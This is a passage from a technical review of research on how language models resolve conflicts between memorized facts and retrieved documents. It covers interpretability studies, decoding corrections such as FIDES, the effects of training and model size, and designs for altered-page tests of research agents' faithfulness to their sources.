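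This head was specific to geography. It mostly promoted geographical words, and the same change failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many subjects. There, the model gave both the remembered answer and the one in the prompt less often, and other answers more often.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the remembered answer and the one in the prompt reach the prompt's last token, where the model makes its prediction. They blocked that token's access to one part of the prompt at a time. When GPT-2 XL was going to give the remembered capital, blocking the false capital in the prompt made the remembered one more probable, while blocking the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. So the sentence with the false answer also helped the model recall the true one.

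If the same thing happens in a research agent, the manufacturer's name on page 3 could be enough to prompt the model to recall a headcount of 12,000, even if the page lists 9,000.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a prompt with two sentences, one containing the capital it remembered and the other a false capital. The model chose the remembered capital 97.6% of the time, but it now mostly copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country. If a research agent copied a claim from a page in this way, its citation would meet the causal condition for faithfulness, even though memory had influenced which page it chose.

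Jin and colleagues switched off a group of attention heads that worked against the answer the researchers wanted, rather than changing a single head. On questions about capitals, this raised the average share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8% across eight models. Switching off a different group raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

The heads the researchers found using capital cities also affected answers about official languages, countries and continents. These subjects are all geographical, so this is a less demanding test than CounterFact. Switching off heads also improved answers to general questions when the models were given retrieved passages, by an average of 6.2% on a measure of how often the correct answer appeared. But the largest model had 13 billion weights, and the researchers didn't measure what other abilities the models lost.

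### Losing what the model has read

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers that contained unsupported or contradictory claims even though the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. They used Llama2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked such claims, and calculated two scores for each answer.

The first measures how closely a new token matches the part of the retrieved text that an attention head focuses on:

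external context score = cosine similarity (average hidden state of the head's most-attended context tokens, hidden state of the new token)

The researchers took the 10% of context tokens that the head attended to most. Cosine similarity is high when two hidden states point in a similar direction.

The second score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction:

parametric knowledge score = Jensen–Shannon divergence (next-token probabilities before the layer, probabilities after it)

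The divergence is zero when the layer changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The researchers averaged both scores over all the tokens in an answer.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average external context score for truthful answers than for answers with hallucinations. The heads most strongly linked to hallucinations tended to be copying heads, which carry tokens from one place to another. Late feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores when the answer contained hallucinations.

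Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that the copying heads usually find the right text, but the model loses that information as it writes, and the late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. In the manufacturer example, a head could focus on 9,000 and the model could still write 12,000.

The scores are only rough measures of these processes. A feed-forward layer can change the prediction by improving the grammar or drawing an inference, which would raise the parametric knowledge score without adding a remembered fact. The external context score measures similarity of meaning, so a claim could score well just by being on the same subject as the page.

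To test for cause and effect, the researchers disrupted the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes lowered the probability the model assigned to truthful answers more than similar changes elsewhere did. This shows that the components matter for truthful answers, but when a truthful answer becomes less probable, the model doesn't necessarily give a remembered one instead.

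ReDeEP combines the two scores in a regression to predict whether an answer contains unsupported text. In the paper's tests, it significantly outperformed existing detectors on RAGTruth and on a second dataset, Dolly. Such a detector could flag a suspicious sentence without opening the page, but it could also flag sentences that weren't written from memory.

The studies also disagree about which parts of the model supply remembered facts. Jin and colleagues found that removing late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on GPT-2 XL's answers, whereas ReDeEP attributes hallucinations to those layers. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Attention heads can also supply remembered facts, as well as carry information from the page. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes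 a head in GPT-2 small that can itself map a country to its capital.

### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that one model component can contribute to the use of both memory and context, so components don't divide neatly into two groups. They call this superposition. Using their ParaConflict test set, they found that attention heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also found that adjusting several heads at once doesn't always match the combined effects of adjusting each one separately.

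Switching off a "memory head" is therefore an unreliable way to make a model follow the page. A head that favors memory in one-sentence conflicts might help the model use the page in a longer text. Li, Chen and Tong propose JuICE, a method that runs the model twice to reduce this problem and needs no further training. They report consistent improvements across 11 datasets and 6 model architectures.

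Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural part of the 2023 study on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. They confirmed that models generally answered from memory more often when they were larger and when the country was more familiar, although familiarity made no difference in the two largest Qwen3 models. The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded.

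Each prompt included a sentence giving a false capital for a country. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. It did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country, and 71.0% of the time without "Of course". Qwen3-32B gave the remembered capital 2.1% of the time in the question-and-answer format and 95.2% of the time with "Of course".

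These results may matter more for reports than for chat answers. An agent drafting "The company employs" has to complete its own sentence, which is closer to the second and third formats than to a direct question. If the effect carries over, a model that reliably gives page 3's 9,000 when asked could still write 12,000 in a report. But Fouilhé and colleagues used short, unformatted prompts that didn't tell the model to follow the page, and commercial agents usually get much more guidance.

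Irrelevant text had no consistent effect either. The researchers inserted about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while Qwen3-4B followed it 28.2 percentage points less often. Fu and colleagues found that irrelevant text made two other models rely more on memory, but this may not be true of every model family. By contrast, replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage supporting the false capital made all 31 models give that answer more often.

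Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden states after each layer into predictions, but didn't repeat the experiments on individual heads. In all the model families, the remembered answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This agrees with the earlier finding that the conflict arises in later layers.

A model's hidden states may also show that its memory and the page conflict. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that statements contradicting a model's memory produced hidden states distinguishable from those produced by statements agreeing with it. They trained a small program to recognize the difference, which was generally clearer in later layers and less clear when irrelevant text was present. A developer could use such a program to make an agent check the manufacturer's headcount, even if the agent's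 text never mentions a disagreement.

### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

Context-aware decoding doesn't require finding the right heads. It runs the model twice for each new token, once with the page and once without it, and uses the difference to strengthen the page's influence:

adjusted logits = (1 + a) × logits with the page − a × logits without the page

The number a sets the strength of the correction. At a = 0, the model writes as usual. Suppose a = 1, page 3 gives the headcount as 9,000 and the model remembers 12,000:

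| Next token | Logit with the page | Logit without the page | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 × 2.0 − 0 = 4.0 |
| 12,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

The page makes 9,000 more probable and 12,000 less probable, but without the correction the model would still favour 12,000. The correction amplifies the page's effect, so 9,000 becomes the model's answer. If these were the only two choices, the probability of 9,000 would rise from 38% to 88%. In this example, any value of a above 0.2 would change the answer.

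The same formula doesn't help with an evidence gap. Suppose page 3 has no headcount and 12,000 has a logit of 3.0 with or without the page. The formula leaves the logit at 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0. If the page's description of the company helps the model recall the number, the logit with the page might be 3.5, and the formula would raise it to 4.0. The formula strengthens whatever the page makes more probable, including a fact the model recalls because of the page but that the page doesn't state. This follows from the formula, but the experiments here mostly use pages that contain an answer.

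Its results with conflicting pages are mixed. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it raised the share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed a false statement about a capital from 53.7% to 95.5%. But in tests by Gao, Zhang and colleagues on passages with several altered facts, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for matching the expected answers from 28.0 to 16.0 out of 100. This may be because the correction applies to every token, including words such as "the" and "of", where there is no conflict.

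### Correcting some words more than others

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, use the same formula but calculate a new value of a for each token. They combine three signals:

1. **Opposition:** how much the next-token probabilities differ with and without the page.
2. **Shift:** how much the hidden states differ between the two runs.
3. **Noise:** how much the prediction changes between the middle layer and the last one when the model has the page.

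The strength of the correction is then

a = max(0.1, 1.5 × (0.5 × opposition + 0.3 × shift + 0.2 × noise))

In a sentence about the manufacturer, the correction should be strong at the headcount and weak at "the company". In the researchers' test, the average value of a was 0.84 for tokens in the answer and 0.25 for function words.

The table shows their results for Llama3-8B. Context fidelity is meant to be the share of answers that match the page. Exact match is meant to cover all questions in a test, including those asked without a page. AdaCAD, another variant, sets the correction for a whole response.

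| Method | Context fidelity with conflict | Exact match with conflict | Context fidelity without conflict | Exact match without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.2% | 34.5% | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.6% | 30.3% | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| AdaCAD | 84.2% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| FIDES | 88.2% | 43.4% | 91.3% | 80.6% |

Context-aware decoding with a fixed correction made the model follow a page that contradicted its memory more often, but it did worse than no correction when the two agreed. FIDES did better in both cases. It had the highest context fidelity in all 18 combinations of models and conflict tests. On the test in the table, Llama3-70B's context fidelity was 92.5% with FIDES and 73.5% without a correction.

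But some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. In one follow-up test, every question came with a page, so context fidelity and exact match should have been identical under the paper's definitions, but they were 87.65% and 42.88%. The average correction of 0.84 is also higher than the formula allows. Noise can't exceed 1, so the reported answer-token averages of 0.58 for opposition and 0.08 for shift limit the average correction to about 0.77. FIDES may still be better than a fixed correction, but these discrepancies make the size of the improvement uncertain.

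### Using these methods in a research agent

Context-aware decoding needs the model's full set of logits, and FIDES also needs its hidden states. Changing individual heads requires access to the model's internal calculations. A developer who runs an open-weight model has all of this access, but someone using a commercial research agent through a website doesn't. Running the model twice also takes longer. On Llama3-8B, FIDES took about twice as long per token as ordinary generation.

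A research agent raises another problem, because its context contains its own plans and notes as well as web pages. Suppose its plan includes a headcount of 12,000 that the model remembered, while page 3 gives 9,000. If the developer removes the whole context for the second run, the formula will count the plan as evidence and may strengthen 12,000. If the developer removes only the web pages, the agent's notes may still contain the 9,000, and the correction will have less effect. The developer would have to separate text that came from pages, including anything copied into the notes, from text that the model supplied itself.

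The tests of these corrections mostly used short answers. FIDES limited answers to 128 tokens, and its main tests supplied a single passage in English. They didn't cover conflicting sources, or a report in which most sentences combine facts from different pages. Some developers instead train models to follow the page, which avoids the second run when the model writes.

None of the corrections checks whether the page is right. If page 3's 9,000 is a misprint, the calculation in the first table does not change, and the model writes 9,000 instead of the correct 12,000. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow wrong or deliberately altered evidence.

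## How do model size and training change reliance on the page?

A larger model remembers more facts that could displace what is on the page, but it also tends to follow instructions better, so it may use the page more reliably when prompted to. Studies of model size have reached opposite conclusions. A common kind of training can make models rely less on the page. Researchers have countered this by training models on altered pages, though mostly in tests with short answers.

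### Four results on size

In the 2021 name-swapping experiment by Longpre and colleagues, larger models kept their remembered answers more often. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found the same when comparing two sizes of Llama 2. But *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models gave up remembered answers more readily. Triedman and Shmatikov summarize ConflictBank, a 2024 collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, as showing that larger models are more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones in the same family.

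| Study | Models | What the model received | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5, 60 million to 11 billion weights, trained on Natural Questions | A passage with the answer swapped | Kept the remembered answer more often |
| Bi and colleagues | Llama-2-chat, 7 and 13 billion weights | A description written by GPT-4, with the answer swapped | Kept the remembered answer more often |
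| Zhou and colleagues | InstructGPT, 0.3 to 175 billion weights | A passage with the answer swapped | Kept it less often on facts each model knew, but more often across all questions |
| ConflictBank | Different sizes within model families | Claims, with or without evidence | More susceptible to conflicts |

The ConflictBank result is ambiguous, because "susceptible" could mean that larger models kept their memorized answers or that false evidence misled them more often. All four results come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

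### More facts to remember

Zhou and colleagues tested the same four models in two ways. When they tested each model only on questions it could answer without a passage, the memorization ratio generally fell as models grew. The ratio rose on the full set of questions because the larger models knew more of the answers. The models could answer 121, 132, 756 and 2,773 questions unaided, from smallest to largest.

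The largest model gave its remembered answer to 32.1% of its 2,773 questions, or about 890. The smallest couldn't have done so more than 121 times, even if it had kept every answer it knew. In general,

share of questions answered from memory = share the model remembers × share of those answers it keeps

Suppose a small model remembers 5% of the headcounts an agent looks up and keeps half of those remembered figures when a page disagrees. It will write a remembered figure 2.5% of the time. A large model that remembers 60% and keeps only a fifth will do so 12% of the time. The large model is more likely to accept page 3's 9,000, but it puts more remembered headcounts into reports because it remembers more of them.

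Better instruction following may explain why the large InstructGPT model gave up its answers more readily. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues offered "I don't know" as a choice when the documents didn't contain the answer. Changing the prompt helped the largest model use it correctly but didn't consistently help the smaller ones. The largest model was also a later version than the others, so its training may account for some of the difference.

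Longpre and colleagues' T5 models had no comparable training in following instructions. They were trained only to answer questions, and many of the test answers had appeared in that training. On those answers, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. The added size helped the models memorize their training answers but did not make them better at following a request to use the passage.

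### How the tests differ

The result from Bi and colleagues is harder to explain, because their models had all learned to follow instructions. Their test set, ConFiQA, asks about well-known people, places and works. Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time and Llama-2-13B 55.3%. More advanced models did so even less often, including Llama-3-8B (35.8%), GPT-4 (32.6%) and GPT-4o (12.1%). Bi and colleagues conclude that models tend to become less faithful to the passage as they grow and their training improves, but call for more experiments to confirm this.

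Some of the passages contain obvious signs of editing. One describes *Gully Boy*, a film about a rapper in Mumbai, as American. Its second sentence begins "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the software treated "in" as an abbreviation of India and replaced it. A more capable model may be more likely to detect such errors and rely less on the passage.

The scoring may also penalize more advanced models. A response doesn't count as following the passage if it mentions the original answer or disputes the altered one. So a model fails if it reports the passage's answer and adds that that answer is wrong, although a reader of a research report might prefer that response.

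The lack of an explicit instruction doesn't explain all the low scores. Adding "based on the given text" to the question raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.0% to 38.3%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 35.8% to 25.7%.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and also found that larger ones generally answered from memory more often. Size therefore probably increased reliance on memory in many older models when they weren't instructed to use the page. But we can't assume the trend holds for current models, since most of those Jeripity Venkata tested in 2026 followed a single sentence that contradicted their memory almost every time.

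### Asking what Bob thinks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt could make a model of a given size follow the page. Their most effective single change was to present the passage as someone's opinion. The prompt quoted the passage after "Bob said", then asked the question "in Bob's opinion". A model can answer a factual question from memory, but it has to read the passage to find out what Bob thinks.

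They also placed up to 16 worked examples before the question. In some runs the examples used ordinary passages and correct answers, and in others they used passages with a swapped answer. The table shows the memorization ratio for the 175-billion-weight model on Natural Questions.

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
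| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Written instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and written instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The ordinary examples made the model rely more on memory with every prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the model could answer the examples without reading the passages. The altered examples, which could only be answered from the passages, made the model rely less on memory.

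The prompts hardly affected the model's answers when the passage was unaltered. They also helped when the passage didn't contain the answer. With no examples, the combined prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the large model chose "I don't know" from 30.6% to 87.8%, although the test had only about 50 such questions. Llama-2-7B lost more accuracy on answerable questions. With examples, the combined prompt raised its score on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered its score on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%.

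A developer could word an agent's notes in a similar way, for example "according to page 3, the company has 9,000 employees". Zhou and colleagues didn't test notes or reports, so it's uncertain whether this would help.

### Why instruction tuning can undo its own gains

Developers usually turn a newly trained language model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this tuning at first makes a model better at using a document that comes with a request, as we would expect, but that the improvement then reverses.

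Researchers tuned three models with about 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three common collections of requests, and repeatedly tested them on passages that contradicted well-known facts. On one collection, Llama 2 initially gave the passage's answer about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in the tuning, then fell to around 35%. Telling the model to prioritize the passage didn't prevent the decline. Its average score on standard tests kept rising, so a developer watching only those tests would have missed the problem.

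The explanation rests on a difference between two kinds of training example. If a passage mentions that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model can learn her instrument only from the passage. If it mentions that Einstein played the violin, the model may already know. Goyal and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. At first, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, so they have the most influence on the weights. The model learns to use the passage.
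2. As it learns, those errors shrink.
3. Examples like Einstein's now have more influence. The model can reduce its remaining errors on them by relying on memory, so its reliance on the passage falls.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the balance can change. An example's influence is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose p starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein, which gives influences of 0.95 and 0.40. If later training raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.80, the influences become 0.05 and 0.20, so Einstein's example now has four times the influence of Emmy's. Goyal and colleagues proved that the same rise and fall occurs in a simplified model with one layer and one attention head.

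They also removed different kinds of examples from Alpaca, one of the three collections:

- **Examples naming countries or capitals (5% of the data):** reliance on the passage still fell in a test about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorizing the facts in the test.
- **Examples without any accompanying text (about 70%):** reliance still fell.
- **The 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the accompanying text:** reliance hardly fell.

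The last result is the best evidence for their explanation. They found the same with SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Training on the full set first increased reliance on the passage and then reduced it, but training without the easiest quarter didn't cause that decline. However, training on the filtered version of Alpaca led to lower scores on standard tests, and such filtering is difficult for the many collections that don't separate the request from the accompanying text.

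Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using text supplied by the user. In a 2024 version of the paper, they noted that few examples in three instruction-tuning collections depended on such text. They marked the examples that did with a special token during training, and the models used supplied text better when the prompt included the token. But a shortage of text-dependent examples can't be the whole cause, because reliance on supplied text also fell when Goyal and colleagues kept only examples with accompanying text.

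This mechanism might make the later decline steeper in larger models, because a model that knows more can answer more of its training examples from memory. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this, because their three models were about the same size.

### Training on altered pages

If examples that agree with memory cause the decline, adding examples that contradict memory should help. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names, equal to 25% of the original training set. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on news questions.

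On unaltered passages, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for the training questions but rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for new questions whose answers hadn't appeared in training. Some loss on the training questions is unsurprising because memorized answers had been helping there, and the gain on new questions matters more for a research agent.

Goyal and colleagues tried the same idea with less success. They added swapped-name passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, and the model followed altered biographies more often. It didn't improve at giving famous sayings a new ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

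Accuracy on SQuAD also fell from 76% to 62%. The passages in SQuAD contain the correct answers, so a model that had learned to follow the page should have done well. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. An agent with this tendency might be less likely to write 12,000 even when page 3 gives that figure.

In Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses to the same altered passage. One passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response follows the passage and ends with Komšić, while the rejected one follows memory and ends with Charles III. Training then reduces

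loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred response) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected response)])

The old probabilities come from the model before this training. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

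| Model | One altered fact: before | Trained on preferred responses only | Trained on pairs | Several altered facts: before → trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

The gains carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where Llama-2-7B's memorization ratio fell from 44.6% to 1.3%. Training on the preferred responses alone changed almost nothing, and Bi and colleagues conclude that models need to see the rejected responses too. But Longpre and colleagues got a large effect without rejected responses, so Bi and colleagues' comparison training may have been too light.

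The downside appeared small on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy without documents, where scores changed by about two points at most. But that test doesn't measure whether the models still write well or follow complex requests. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores dropped by 37.9%. Shorter answers didn't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length. Sun and colleagues found a related trade-off without extra training. Repeating or explaining the passage improved results on tasks limited to it but worsened them on tasks that needed the model's own knowledge.

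Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested Context-DPO extensively in typical systems that answer from retrieved documents. Their main tests use short answers without citations, and the passages always supply an answer. The training pairs therefore teach a model to prefer the headcount of 9,000 on page 3 over the 12,000 it remembers, but not what to do when page 3 gives no headcount.

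### Rewarding the page or the correct answer

Training can also make a model rely more on memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that teaches models to fall back on memory when a passage is wrong. Its tests also use ConFiQA, but they count the answer from memory as correct, which in the Bobby Moore example would be Charles III.

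The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly despite a wrong passage. Before this training, it did so 13.5% of the time. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Share of wrong passages in training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

When the passages were correct, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 1–2.5 points lower than GRPO. The paper argues that the method does more than teach a model how often passages are wrong, because it had some effect even when only 1% of them were wrong. But the effect was much larger at 50%, so the share of wrong passages does matter.

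GRPO also made the model more resistant to wrong passages as they became more common. An agent rewarded for correct answers while training on unreliable web pages may likewise learn to trust its memory over its sources. This is an inference from short questions with supplied passages. Khan and Bhuyan found that agents trained mainly on correct answers didn't reliably cite more faithfully, so rewarding correct answers is unlikely to fix the problem by itself.

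A reward for grounding would have to favour the page's 9,000 even when the answer key has 12,000. *Beyond Correctness* took a step in this direction by adding a reward to Search-R1, but that reward applied to the reasoning before a short answer. For a cited report, the reward would also have to check each sentence against the page it cites and give credit for leaving out a headcount that no page contains.

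## How can altered documents show whether an agent follows its sources?

Developers who want to reward an agent for using its pages need a way to measure whether it does. One way is to change a fact on the pages and see whether the report changes too. If researchers change the manufacturer's headcount from 12,000 to 9,000 on every page and run the agent, a report with 9,000 almost certainly took it from the pages, while one with 12,000 probably took it from memory. (The planting test for citations leaves the fact itself unchanged.)

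No published study seems to have run the full test on long, cited reports, but several have carried out parts of it.

### Designing the test

The full test has five steps:

1. Save a fixed set of web pages and restrict the agent's search tool to it.
2. Ask the model about facts on those pages several times without documents, and keep the facts it consistently gets right.
3. Change each of those facts on every page that contains it, along with any figures that depend on it, such as revenue per employee.
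4. Have the agent research and write its report from the altered pages.
5. Look for each fact in the report and label it as altered (9,000), original (12,000), hedged (both figures, or one with a warning) or omitted.

The closed-book answers matter because a model that doesn't know the headcount can't write 12,000 from memory. A test with many such facts would make the agent look more faithful to its pages than it is. Researchers should also let the model reason before it answers, since reasoning helps models recall facts they would otherwise miss. The scoring also needs a label for other values, because models sometimes respond to a conflict with a new wrong answer.

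The agent also has to write the report from two control versions of the pages. The unaltered version shows how often each fact gets into the report when the pages and memory agree. In the other version, researchers remove the headcount from every page to see whether the agent still writes 12,000 from memory.

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) used similar controls for short answers. They gave models the original passage, an altered one, an empty one or an unrelated one, and trained another model to answer without any passage. One model with 11 billion weights, trained to decline when the passage was empty or unrelated, declined every time the passage was empty but only 27.7% of the time when it was unrelated. Adding altered passages to the training raised the rate for unrelated passages to 99.3%. An empty page is therefore too easy a control, and researchers should remove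 only the headcount from page 3.

### Calculating the memorization ratio

When applied to a report, the memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues used is the number of claims that match the original facts, divided by the number that match either the original or the altered facts. Suppose researchers alter 200 facts, and the agent's reports give 150 in their altered form, give 30 in their original form and omit 20. The ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 150), or 16.7%. The table compares this invented agent (A) with two others.

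| Agent | Altered | Original | Omitted | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 30 | 20 | 16.7% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 140 | 16.7% |
| C | 150 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

A and B have the same ratio, but B left out 70% of the facts. C never wrote a remembered figure, but it may have dropped 30 facts because they contradicted its memory, which would not affect the ratio. Researchers therefore need to report omissions and hedged claims separately.

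Comparing against the unaltered version helps show whether the alterations caused the omissions. If A leaves out the same 20 facts when the pages are unaltered, the alterations probably had nothing to do with it. If A leaves out only 5, the alterations probably caused about 15 of the omissions.

The version with the facts removed needs a different measure, because the pages contain no altered figure to follow:

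gap-filling rate = original ÷ all removed facts

If A writes 60 of the 200 removed facts anyway, its gap-filling rate is 30%. A would then follow the pages in most conflicts but still fill almost a third of the gaps from memory.

A's 16.7% is based on 180 claims, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points either way if the claims were independent. The true margin is probably wider because claims in the same report share a plan and a set of sources. Tighidet and colleagues had a similar problem, so they calculated their margins by resampling whole documents rather than single questions. Researchers could do the same with whole reports.

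### Four ways to alter a page

The test above changes one fact and leaves the rest of the page as it was. Researchers can also rewrite the rest of the page to fit the new fact, delete the fact, or replace every name and number.

| Alteration | Example | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Change 12,000 to 9,000 | Whether the report follows the page or memory on that fact | The rest of the page may contradict the new figure |
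| Fluent rewrite | Rewrite the page to describe layoffs that left 9,000 employees | The same, with fewer signs of editing | The new page may be more persuasive than an ordinary one |
| Deletion | Remove every mention of the headcount | Whether the agent fills the gap from memory | The agent may work out the figure from other facts |
| Fictional world | Rename the company, its founders and its products, and change the numbers | How much familiarity with the subject helps | The model has no remembered headcount for the renamed company |

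A fictional world shows what an agent can do without relevant memories, as in Xiao and Yu's searches about invented authors. Only a swap or a rewrite can show which figure the agent uses when its memory and the page disagree. Neither shows whether the agent fills gaps from memory, because the altered page still supplies an answer.

### Real articles with fictional twins

In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet and colleagues pair each of 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions and 10 fictional versions. They wrote detailed rules for replacing the names, dates and numbers. If an article reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Other rules keep dates in order and new numbers close to the old ones, which prevents implausible values such as a person living to 800.

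The table shows results for five of the nine models. The last column covers reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and numbers.

| Model | Correct on real articles | Correct on fictional versions | Wrong answers that matched the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
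| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |

The last column divides by wrong answers only, so it isn't a memorization ratio, but we can estimate that ratio for Claude. Claude got 325 of 3,000 such questions wrong, and about 7 of those wrong answers matched the real fact. If we count its 2,675 correct answers as altered answers, the ratio is 7 ÷ 2,682, or about 0.3%.

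A low ratio is unsurprising when the names are fictional, because nothing in the document prompts the model to recall the real fact. Tighidet and colleagues therefore also tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, much like changing the manufacturer's headcount. Only 2.0–3.2% of wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the original fact, so familiar names alone rarely led the models to give remembered answers.

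However, these conditions made it easy to follow the page. The model received one document and one question, was told to use nothing else, and had to answer in one line. A research agent has to find the fact among many pages and carry it through its notes into a report.

Partly altered documents may be slightly harder than fully fictional ones. Claude's accuracy was 91.9% when the researchers replaced 80% of the names and numbers, and 92.3% when they replaced all of them. Five of the other six models tested showed a similar pattern, but the differences were under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

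### A whole world with new names

When a test uses a single document, the model doesn't have to search. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two sets of 6,290 linked pages with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names. In the second set, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

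Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on the same questions about the invented one. A single retrieval step widened this gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between retrieval and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with answering without documents.

Much of the remaining gap arose because the retrieval system found fewer of the right pages in the invented world. When the researchers supplied the right pages, models did at least as well in the invented world as in the real one. If an agent writes a worse report about a fictional manufacturer, it may simply have had trouble finding the pages.

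In a second task, an agent had to get from one page to another by following links. Gu and colleagues counted how often its reasoning mentioned a name that hadn't appeared on any page it had visited. For example, one agent looking for the Brussels page reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although it had read nothing about Belgium. When the agent could see only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned such names in 48% of steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When it could also read the text of the pages, the rates fell to 35% for GPT-5-mini and 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

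Giving the agents the text reduced their use of memory but didn't end it. The same count would be useful in a test of research agents, because a name or number that is in neither the frozen pages nor the user's request must come from somewhere else. But these names appeared in reasoning about which link to follow, not in a cited report.

### Removing the answer

Deleting a fact from an agent's sources doesn't reliably make it answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions, first without tools and then with search over a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every page that supported the answer. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right. The average score was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

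If the agents had always answered from memory, their scores would have stayed near 26%. The paper presents the drop as a sign of dependence on memory, because more than half of the agents' queries started from information that first appeared in their own reasoning. On this account, the agents searched for support for their guesses and failed when they found none. But the drop also shows that they often didn't give answers they could have given from memory. The collection still contained pages that looked relevant but weren't, which may have led the agents to wrong answers.

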